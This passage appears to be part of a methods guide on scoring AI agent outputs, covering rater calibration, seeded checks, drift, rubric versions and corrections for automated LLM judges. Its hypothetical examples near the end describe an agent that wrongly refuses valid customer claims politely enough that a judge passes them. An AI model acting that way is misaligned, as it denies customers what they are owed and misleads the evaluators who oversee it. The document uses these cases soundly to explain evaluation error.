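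Some programmes repeat the calibration test before every scoring session, which may be unnecessary. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) studied 46 experienced essay raters and found that the effect of one test lasted at least three days of scoring. Time away from scoring is a bigger concern. *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* (Finn, Wendler and colleagues, 2018) found that GRE raters became less accurate as the gaps between their scoring sessions grew. A team that scores agents once a month should probably retest its raters each time.

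### Seeded outputs

During scoring, supervisors mix *seeded outputs* into each rater's queue. These have reference scores, but the rater can't tell them from the rest. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira) gives about 5% as a typical seeding rate for English exam boards. In two cases ETS describes, one answer in 20 was a seed for an experienced, stable group of raters, and one in 10 for people who scored only occasionally.

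If an examiner's mark is far from the agreed one, the exam board may stop the examiner from marking, retrain them and check their earlier marks, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). The Welsh exam board WJEC then either keeps the marks, adjusts them or has a senior examiner mark the scripts again. Adjustment works if the examiner was consistently harsh or lenient, but erratic marks need replacing. When a rater of agent outputs fails a check, the team should review everything that rater has scored since last passing one.

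Seeds also have weaknesses. Rhead and colleagues point out that easy seeds make marking look better than it is, that examiners may remember a seed, and that the agreed mark may be wrong if most examiners give a different one. In one ETS case, staff reviewed any seed on which fewer than 60% of scores matched the reference score. Seeds for agent scoring should also come from current agents, because raters might recognise an older model's style and take extra care.

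### When to review a rater

A rater who normally matches 90% of reference scores will match 15 or fewer of 20 seeds about 4% of the time by chance. That is rare enough to make such a result worth reviewing, but a team that checks many raters will see it often. With 50 such raters, each round of checks produces about two false alarms on average, and there is an 89% chance of at least one.

If five of the 50 raters have slipped to 75%, the rule will flag about three of them, along with two raters who are doing fine. A supervisor should therefore start by reading the missed seeds with each flagged rater, and stop the rater only if the misses have a common cause or the rater also does badly on a second set.

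Checking 40 seeds instead of 20 makes the rule much better at finding weak raters, with about the same rate of false alarms:

| Rater's long-run match rate | Flagged at 15 or fewer of 20 | Flagged at 32 or fewer of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% | 56% |
| 75% | 59% | 82% |
| 70% | 76% | 94% |

The drawback is delay, because with one seed in every 20 outputs, a rater must score 400 outputs to reach 20 seeds and 800 to reach 40. A small project needs a higher rate of seeds, or it will finish before the rule can work.

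The calculation also assumes that all seeds are equally hard, but they vary widely in difficulty. In the American programme, differences between answers accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy and differences between raters for only 3%. A good rater can therefore fail because they were given a hard set. The simplest solution is to give everyone the same seeds in different orders.

### Double scoring, adjudication and severity

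Seeds may not be typical outputs, because experts choose them. Double scoring a random sample shows how well raters agree on ordinary outputs, provided the second rater can't see the first score. The sample was 5% in one ETS case and 15% in the American programme, while the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (2021) had two people score every high-school essay.

Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) found that double ratings reduced the error that differences between raters introduced into estimates of students' ability. Each student needs an accurate score, so the expense of a second rating can be worthwhile. A team that wants only an agent's average score usually gains more from scoring new outputs than from scoring the same ones twice.

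Programmes also need a rule for when two scores differ. Some English boards give the student the higher mark unless the gap exceeds a set limit, and others always use the senior examiner's mark. Taking the higher mark is generous to students, but it would inflate an agent's scores. In one ETS case, a gap of more than one point between a human score and a computer program's score led to another human rating, and the final score was the average of all three. Past data from that case suggested this method was more accurate than the alternatives. Averaging suits a criterion such as tone, but if raters disagree about whether a reply offers the right remedy, a senior rater should look up the policy and decide.

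A rater who is always slightly harsh can still have an acceptable match rate. Someone who matches 16 of 20 seeds passes the check above, but if all four misses are one level too low, their scores are 0.2 points too low on average. Supervisors should track the direction of errors as well as their number. They can also compare raters' averages on ordinary outputs if they assign the outputs at random. If scores on a five-level criterion have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 125 random outputs has a standard error of 0.09, so if a rater's average is 0.3 below everyone else's, the gap is probably due to strictness rather than chance.

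### How much scores drift

Large exam programmes report little drift for raters as a group. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises an analysis of three yearly rounds of an American test. Scoring of short English answers became slightly more severe. Essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students' results was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. The study was done by staff of the company, which scores tests commercially and so has an interest in the result.

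A student's result combines many questions, and shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. An agent's score on one criterion has no such protection.

In the 2017 data from the American programme, 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to seeds and were off by an average of 0.15 points on a scale of 0 to 2. The group's accuracy didn't change over the scoring period, but individual raters' accuracy varied considerably from day to day. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, likewise found that the accuracy of some raters of an American literature exam rose or fell as scoring went on, while other raters changed how they used the scale.

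*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national writing exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that their severity was hard to predict from one round to the next. A team that adjusts scores for severity should therefore estimate it again for each round.

Drift can also bring raters closer together. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that it moved towards the mean. Some of that movement may be due to chance, because a rater who looks extreme in one period has often scored an unusual set of outputs and will look more typical in the next.

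The most reassuring figures come from *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, which tested practitioners who rate how well children function in daily life. Their total scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.990 after training, 0.989 a year later and 0.986 after three years. But correlations can stay high even if raters all become harsher or more lenient, and the three-year figures include only 193 of the original 315 people.

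Changes were bigger in the AI projects described earlier than in the exam studies, both in agreement among the students who labelled Setswana tweets and in the ratings of an unchanged research idea. The comparison is loose because the projects and the exam studies measured different things, but it gives no reason to assume that raters of AI outputs will stay consistent without checks.

### Rescoring old outputs

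A team can detect drift across the whole group of raters by mixing old outputs into the current queue and comparing the new scores with the original ones. In one ETS case, staff did this every year with 2,000 answers from the previous three years. The sample included every score from 1 to 5, and staff investigated when the average for answers with the same original score had moved by 0.25 points.

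Choosing old outputs to rescore by their original score can make scoring seem to have drifted when it hasn't. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, show that the usual statistics can be misleading in these studies unless analysts reweight the results. For example, suppose 80% of an agent's replies are acceptable and raters make the correct pass-or-fail decision 90% of the time. They will pass 74% of the replies. Some of the 26% they fail will be acceptable, and most of those will pass when rescored.

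If the team rescores 50 old passes and 50 old fails, about 44 of the passes and 17 of the fails will now pass. The pass rate appears to have risen from 50% to 61%, although the raters are as strict as before. Weighting the two groups by their original shares, 74% passes and 26% fails, brings the new pass rate back to 74%. A team can avoid the problem by drawing old outputs at random. The ETS rule has the same flaw if the original scores came from single raters, because answers that first got a 5 will tend to score slightly lower the second time.

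### Version numbers for the rubric

The team should store the rubric's version number, the rater and the date with every score. Suppose version 2 of the lamp rubric accepts "That should not have happened" as an apology. The replacement reply then gets 2 for acknowledgement instead of 1. If 30% of an agent's replies are like this, its average on that criterion rises by 0.3, even though the agent hasn't changed.

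When a revision changes any reference score, the team should give the revision a new version number and stop averaging old scores with new ones. The team should also correct the seeds and anchors, or raters who apply the new rule properly will fail their checks.

Raters can link two versions of a rubric by scoring a random set of old outputs under version 1 before they learn version 2, and then under version 2. Suppose the outputs originally averaged 3.6, and now average 3.8 under version 1 and 3.5 under version 2. The raters have become 0.2 points more lenient, and the new wording has lowered scores by 0.3. Without the new version 1 scores, the team would see only a fall of 0.1 and might conclude that little had changed.

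### A plan for 1,000 outputs

Suppose a shop wants to score 1,000 replies as pass or fail, 500 from each of two versions of its agent. It has eight raters, three experts and some replies from an earlier round.

| Purpose | Outputs | Who scores each one | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying test | 40 | all eight raters | 320 |
| Reference scores for seeds | 20 | three experts | 60 |
| First score | 1,000 | one rater | 1,000 |
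| Second score for a random sample | 160 | one other rater | 160 |
| Seeds in the queue | 20 | all eight raters | 160 |
| Old replies, chosen at random | 120 | one rater | 120 |
| Adjudication | about 30 | one senior rater | 30 |
| Total | | | 1,850 |

Each rater's queue has 180 replies in random order: 125 for a first score, 20 for a second score, 20 seeds and 15 old replies. Each version of the agent should supply half of every rater's share. The pairs of raters who score the same replies should rotate so that each rater overlaps with all the others, which makes it possible to compare their severity. The adjudication figure is based on raters disagreeing on 18% of the double-scored replies, which is the rate expected if each rater is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent.

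The checks nearly double the work, but much of the extra work is the qualifying test, and raters who go straight on to another round may need only a short one. If money is tight, the old replies are the next thing to cut. With only 120 of them, chance could move the pass rate by up to about 8 points either way, so only a large drift would show. A team needs the old replies to tell whether its agent has improved since last year, but not to compare two agents in the same round, because drift affects both equally.

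### When disagreement is not error

All these controls treat disagreement between raters as a fault. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that this assumes a single true answer exists. Raters may also disagree because the question is subjective or has several plausible answers. If so, forcing a consensus discards information that developers need to build and evaluate a model.

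*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates such variation from errors, which come from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or trouble with the software. It cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences about AI answers. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of these disagreements came purely from errors. Yet major public datasets of this kind contain only one person's judgement or a single consensus label for each example, so a model trained on them can't learn how opinions vary.

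The figures don't apply directly to rubrics. Choosing a preferred answer leaves more room for taste than deciding whether a refund meets a written policy, and a case that isn't purely an error may still involve some error.

There is also a good case for a single standard. A customer's claim is either valid or not, and the shop would treat people unfairly if the result depended on who judged it. Training raises agreement in some trials, so at least part of the disagreement must come from misunderstanding. A team that accepts every difference as a legitimate view also has no reason to fix a vague criterion.

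Exam boards use a single standard, even though they know its limits, because each student needs one grade. Rhead and colleagues estimate that a student's chance of getting the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would produce, ranges from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in an English language and literature one. They acknowledge that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, but the boards' systems don't record the alternatives. Counting every legitimate mark would raise these figures, so the low figure for English partly reflects how much room the subject leaves for judgement.

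For agent outputs, whether raters need a single standard can depend on the criterion. They need one for the remedy, the facts and the policy, but may not need one for tone, level of detail or how to weigh acceptable options.

When it is unclear whether raters really disagree or were careless, the team can have them score the same outputs again a few weeks later. If two raters disagree on 30% of replies but each repeats their own earlier verdict 95% of the time, carelessness explains the disagreement on only about 5% of replies, and the rest must come from stable differences. Some of those differences may still come from misreading the rubric, which the trainer can correct, so the raters should give their reasons. Training should not make raters agree when one thinks a joke is friendly and the other finds it flippant.

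### Reporting a spread of scores

Suppose ten customers use a scale of 1 to 5 to rate the tone of two replies about the broken lamp. One reply is formal. The other reads, "Sounds like your lamp had a smashing trip! Your refund is on its way."

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Joking | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |

The averages are identical, but the joke would annoy half of these customers. The team should publish how many people chose each level, and keep the individual scores so that others can analyse them. If it expects certain groups to differ, such as new and regular customers, it should name the groups before scoring and report each one separately. Searching for groups afterwards will nearly always find a difference.

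Ten people are too few to measure a split accurately. If five out of ten dislike a reply, the true share among all customers could be from about 20% to 80%. Asking 100 people narrows this to 40–60%, but doing so for just ten replies would take 1,000 ratings, as many as the plan above needs for its first scores. It makes sense to do this only for a few typical replies, and only on criteria where customers' wishes differ.

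The shop still has to decide which reply to send. It could set a limit in advance, for example that no more than one customer in ten may rate the tone as 1. In this sample, only the formal reply would meet that limit, although the joke has the same average.

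## Human raters compared with automated judges

The plan for scoring 1,000 replies needed 1,850 human ratings. An automated judge could score every reply at a small fraction of the cost, but developers first need to know how close its scores are to trained raters' scores.

### How a judge applies a rubric

A program sends a language model the task, the agent's output and the rubric, with instructions to return scores in a fixed format. Some teams send the whole rubric at once, while others send a separate request for each criterion. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that answers one yes-or-no question at a time and quotes the passage that supports its answer. The share of questions an output passes becomes a score from 1 to 5.

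In EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues give the judge the findings of automatic checks on arithmetic and sources, along with a description of what deserves a 1, a 3 or a 5. The judge then scores each part of the work. A task passes if the weighted average is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

The researchers tested this design by planting 472 faults, such as a changed price or a citation to the wrong page. The full judge caught 91% of them, while a judge with only the rubric caught 83%. The difference was largest for changed values, at 86% against 68%. But the full judge also flagged 12% of 120 unaltered claims. The researchers did not test the simpler judge on unaltered claims, so some of the full judge's advantage may come from flagging more often.

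### Testing a judge against people

Developers test a judge by having it score outputs that people have also scored, using the same rubric and source material. At least two people should score each output, because the judge's agreement with one person is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. A kappa of 0.63 would be good for the quality of advice but very poor for MKA's factual checks, on which experts reached 0.996.

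An automated judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two raters each score 90% of replies correctly as pass or fail, and their errors are independent. They will agree 82% of the time. An equally accurate judge whose errors are also independent will agree with each of them 82% of the time, and a perfect judge will do so 90% of the time. Matching human agreement therefore suggests that a judge is about as good as one typical rater. However, a judge that shares the raters' errors, such as favoring long answers, can match human agreement while being less accurate than they are.

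EverydayBench's automated judge agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. The raters and the judge, GPT-5.4, scored 72 parts of the agents' work from 16 tasks. The judge's average kappa with the raters was 0.628, and the raters' kappa with each other was 0.642. When the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, its kappas with the raters were 0.625 and 0.696, and the raters' kappa with each other was 0.570. The test is too small to show whether the judge or the raters agreed better, because the raters' kappa with each other changed between comparisons by about five times the difference between the two kappas in the first.

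The human raters also saw the same automatic findings about sources as the judge, so a wrong finding could have misled raters and judge alike and raised their agreement. On the source checks, where two people independently labelled 90 claims, the judge agreed with the human labels less (kappa 0.71) than the two people agreed with each other (0.81).

### Agreement on each criterion

An overall kappa can hide criteria that the judge applies badly. Ji and colleagues studied what happens when a user asks a model to answer in a role, such as a cardiologist. Three people checked the judge on 100 pairs of responses, making 2,443 yes-or-no judgements. The judge's overall kappa with each person was 0.693, 0.596 and 0.700, compared with 0.619 between people, but its agreement varied widely by quality:

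| Quality | Judge's kappa with the three people | How the researchers used the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 0.76–0.78 | As measurements |
| Complete, usable procedure | 0.73–0.78 | As measurements |
| No unsupported specifics | 0.49–0.63 | For direction only |
| Keeps to earlier commitments | 0.43–0.57 | For direction only |
| Suitable tone and genre | 0.36–0.54 | For description only |
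| Consistent style across turns | 0.06–0.51 | For description only |

Human raters also agreed poorly with each other on the last two qualities, so a better automated judge might not have helped. Ji and colleagues published those scores but drew no quantitative conclusions from them. Other teams should do the same, or have only human raters score such criteria and report how much their ratings vary.

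High agreement on single outputs isn't always enough to make a judge reliable for comparing agents. The judge's kappas for factual correctness were between 0.69 and 0.80. Yet when four judges scored the same 200 pairs, two scored answers given in a role as slightly more correct and two scored them as slightly less correct, with estimated differences from +0.08 to −0.15 points on the five-point scale. A judge's slight bias toward one style of answer can easily outweigh a difference that small. All four judges scored procedures as more complete when a role was used, by about half a point. Before relying on a small difference between two agents, a team should check whether a judge from another developer gives the same result.

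### A judge that failed on newer models

The Center for AI Safety tested an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index. The judge was an agent that opened the AI's work and the professional's work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers tuned a single threshold so that the judge's overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then ran it on two models it had not seen:

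| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The tuning made the judge's totals match the human raters', but the judge could still have passed different outputs. Relying on it for later models also meant assuming that it would make the same errors on them. Even if the judge passed every GPT-5.5 output that people accepted, the other 11.65 percentage points of its pass rate must have come from the 93.75% of outputs that people rejected. It therefore passed at least 12% of GPT-5.5's rejected outputs and, by the same calculation, at least 11% of Opus 4.8's. For the earlier models, that share cannot have been much above 3%.

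This is probably because the newer models' failures looked better. GPT-5.5's bathroom image seemed convincing until somebody opened the 3D model behind it. To catch such a fault, the judge has to operate professional software well, which the agents it scores still can't do.

Despite these errors, the judge's ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.90. Scoring errors don't change a ranking as long as better agents still get higher scores. Agents that produce more acceptable work usually produce more polished failures too, and both raise the judge's pass rate. A developer could have learned from the judge that the new models were better than the old ones, but not whether a client would accept one output in six or one in sixteen.

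The judge's rankings are less reliable when models score close together. On the benchmark's 240 projects, its figures correspond to 45 passes for Opus 4.8 and 43 for GPT-5.5, while human raters passed 20 and 15. The judge's figures separate the models by only two projects, which could easily have gone the other way.

A judge can also rank two agents in the wrong order if one agent's mistakes are more persuasive than the other's. Suppose 70% of agent A's replies to customers are acceptable and 65% of agent B's are, and the judge passes 95% of the acceptable replies from both. Suppose it also passes 10% of A's bad replies but 40% of B's, because B refuses valid claims more politely. It will then pass about 70% of A's replies and 76% of B's, and rank B first even though A is better.

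### Whether to split the criteria

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether a judge should score many small criteria or apply a whole rubric at once. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that simpler methods worked better. RubricsTree, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed at Google Research, breaks the assessment of health advice into more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.876 with experts' scores, compared with 0.291 for an existing method.

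The studies tested different things:

| | RAND | RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with split criteria | School essays and responses to harmful requests | Questions to a personal health agent |
| Who split the criteria | A language model | Eight health researchers and engineers, led by a physician |
| Alternative | The original rubric in one request | Broad principles, scored holistically |
| Measure | Average distance from the human score | Intraclass correlation and kappa |

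In RAND's test, splitting the rubric into separate criteria nearly always increased the error. GPT-4o's scores for essays were off by an average of 11.9% of the scale with the whole rubric and 15.5% with split criteria. For responses to harmful requests, the error rose from 10.5% to 19.6%. The researchers had tuned the weights of the split criteria on artificial examples, which may have differed too much from the real ones. Splitting may also suit the second task badly because whether a model complied with a harmful request is close to a yes-or-no question, and averaging partial scores pulls the result towards the middle.

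RAND's headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the whole-rubric method on newer models with the same method on weaker ones. It mostly reflects the difference between the models, so it isn't evidence against splitting the rubric.

RubricsTree had a weaker baseline, because broad principles don't specify what good advice contains. It also used an intraclass correlation, which in its usual form ignores whether a judge is consistently harsh or lenient. A judge that scored every answer one point too high could therefore get a perfect result on that measure but a poor one on RAND's.

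Another limitation is the expert panel, which had six members, only one of them a physician, and was "mostly" separate from the panel that wrote the criteria. A test with planted errors further supports RubricsTree. When Zhang and colleagues gave the health agent false data about a user, such as invented sleep or heart-rate readings, RubricsTree lowered the score in at least 97% of cases. The older method did so in only 49% to 58%, not much better than chance.

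The most useful comparison for resolving the clash is in RAND's own report. Experts had written a list of 1 to 22 items for each of 48 biology questions, and the researchers gave judges either the full list or one item at a time:

| Judge | Error with the full list | Error with one item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
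| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |

Separate requests helped the weaker judges and slightly hurt the stronger ones, although most of these differences could be due to chance. All four models are now old, and current ones may have less trouble with a long list.

The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. RubricsTree probably gained mostly from replacing vague principles with specific criteria from experts. RAND found that a language model can make a good rubric worse by rewriting it, which fits the poor results of model-written criteria in RubricBench. Dev and colleagues recommend the whole rubric as the default, which seems sensible if experts wrote it and its criteria are specific. A team can then try separate requests on outputs with reference scores and keep using separate requests only if they reduce the error.

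### Predicting individual raters

An automated judge normally gives one score, even when people reasonably differ. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict how each human rater would score a conversation with an IT help system.

GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation, covering qualities such as naturalness, citations and overall satisfaction. A small neural network then used the probability GPT-3.5 gave each possible answer to predict how a particular rater would score the conversation. Some of the network's parameters were shared across all raters, while others captured each person's rating habits. The network learned from 741 ratings that 24 people gave to artificial conversations. The final test used 223 real conversations, each rated by the person who had taken part in it.

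On a satisfaction scale of 1 to 4, the network's typical error was 0.42, compared with 0.90 for GPT-3.5's own scores. Its correlation with the raters' scores was 0.35, compared with 0.14 for GPT-3.5. Removing the personal parameters raised the error to 0.60 and lowered the correlation to 0.20, a larger decline than removing either stage of training caused.

The small error is hard to reconcile with the low correlation. Predicting the same average score for every conversation gave an error of 0.82, and a method with a correlation of 0.35 should do only slightly better. The researchers may have calculated the correlation separately for each rater. If so, most of the improvement came from learning how generously each rater scored, and the network was still poor at telling a good conversation from a bad one.

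Better answers to the detailed questions would improve the network's predictions. When it received a rater's own answers to the other eight questions, its correlation with that rater's satisfaction score reached 0.72. A current model might supply better answers than GPT-3.5 did. But the method needs past ratings from every person it imitates. A shop could use it to estimate how its regular raters would disagree about the tone of a new reply, but not how customers it has never surveyed would react.

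### Correcting the judge with a human sample

For an agent's average score, a judge doesn't have to be unbiased if developers can measure its bias. They can divide the work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the agent's outputs.
2. Have trained people score the sample without seeing the judge's scores.
3. Have the judge score every output, including the sample.
4. Calculate how much higher or lower the judge scored the sample than the people did, on average.
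5. Subtract that difference from the judge's average on the remaining outputs.

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected average = judge's average on the other outputs − average of (judge's score − human score) in the sample

Suppose a shop has 2,000 replies from one agent, and people score 200 of them as pass or fail:

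| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| People fail | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 157 | 43 | 200 |

The automated judge passed 78.5% of the sample and the human raters passed 70%, so the judge's pass rate was 8.5 percentage points too high. The judge passed 1,440 of the other 1,800 replies, or 80%. Subtracting the 8.5-point excess gives a corrected pass rate of 71.5%.

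The uncertainty has two parts, one from each set of replies:

variance = p × (1 − p) / n + (variance of judge's score − human score) / m

Here p is the judge's pass rate on the other replies, n is the number of those replies and m is the sample size. The first part is 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,800, or 0.00009. In the sample, the difference between the two scores is 1 for 24 replies, −1 for 7 and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.148. Dividing this by the sample size of 200 gives 0.00074 for the second part. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two parts, about 2.9 points, so the 95% margin is 5.6 points either way.

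With the 200 human scores alone, the margin would be 6.4 points. This judge is so inaccurate that its 1,800 extra scores reduce the margin only as much as about 50 more human ratings would. If it had wrongly passed 7 replies in the sample and wrongly failed 3, the margin would be 3.7 points, and people would have to score about 580 replies to match that without the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which uses a different correction based on the judge's error rates, likewise finds that a corrected judge can beat human scoring alone if the judge is accurate enough.

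*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that extra judged outputs reduce the uncertainty without adding bias. But they reduce only the first part of the variance, which is already small here. The shop would gain much more from a better judge or a larger human sample.

A poor judge can even make the estimate worse. In this example, that happens once it disagrees with people on roughly a fifth of the replies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refinement that avoids the problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

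corrected average = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other outputs − judge's average in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method's estimate, 70 + (80 − 78.5) = 71.5%. Setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The weight that minimises the variance here is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 70.9% with a margin of 5.2 points.

The correction applies only to the average and doesn't show which of the 1,800 replies the judge got wrong, so a shop that wants to stop wrongful refusals from reaching customers still needs people to check individual replies. The correction also assumes the human scores are right, so any mistake the raters share will carry over into the result.

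### When to redo the correction

A new agent needs a new human sample, even if the judge and the rubric stay the same. The temptation to skip it is strong, particularly with the correction based on error rates. If a judge passes 95% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, the true pass rate is

(judge's pass rate − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40)

A team might measure these two rates once and apply them to every agent. Suppose the rates are right for agent A, 70% of whose replies are acceptable. The judge passes 78.5% of A's replies, and the formula correctly returns 70%. Only 65% of agent B's replies are acceptable, but B's mistakes are more persuasive, and the judge passes 70% of its unacceptable replies. The judge passes 86% of B's replies overall, and the formula returns 84%. B now appears to be 14 points ahead of A when it is actually 5 points behind. Without any correction, B would have appeared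 to be 8 points ahead.

Fiedler found such a reversal in real data on two models' answers to biology questions. A comparison that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher, with high confidence. To detect this risk, Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model. J is the share of good answers the judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when judging Gemma.

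*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) follows the safer practice of making a separate correction for every combination of task, model and set-up. The corrections were for a program that extracts answers from text, not an automated judge.

Developers should also draw a new sample when they change the judge's model or instructions, revise the rubric, or see a change in the mix of tasks. For example, if the judge scores the agent accurately on late deliveries but too high on damage claims, its average bias will grow in a month with more damage claims, even though neither the judge nor the agent has changed.

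If nothing seems to have changed, human raters can check the judge by scoring a small random sample each month. In the shop's example, 50 human scores would measure the judge's average bias to within about 11 points either way. That is enough to detect a sharp drop in the judge's accuracy but not a gradual drift, so the shop should also pool the monthly samples for as long as the agent, the judge and the rubric stay the same.
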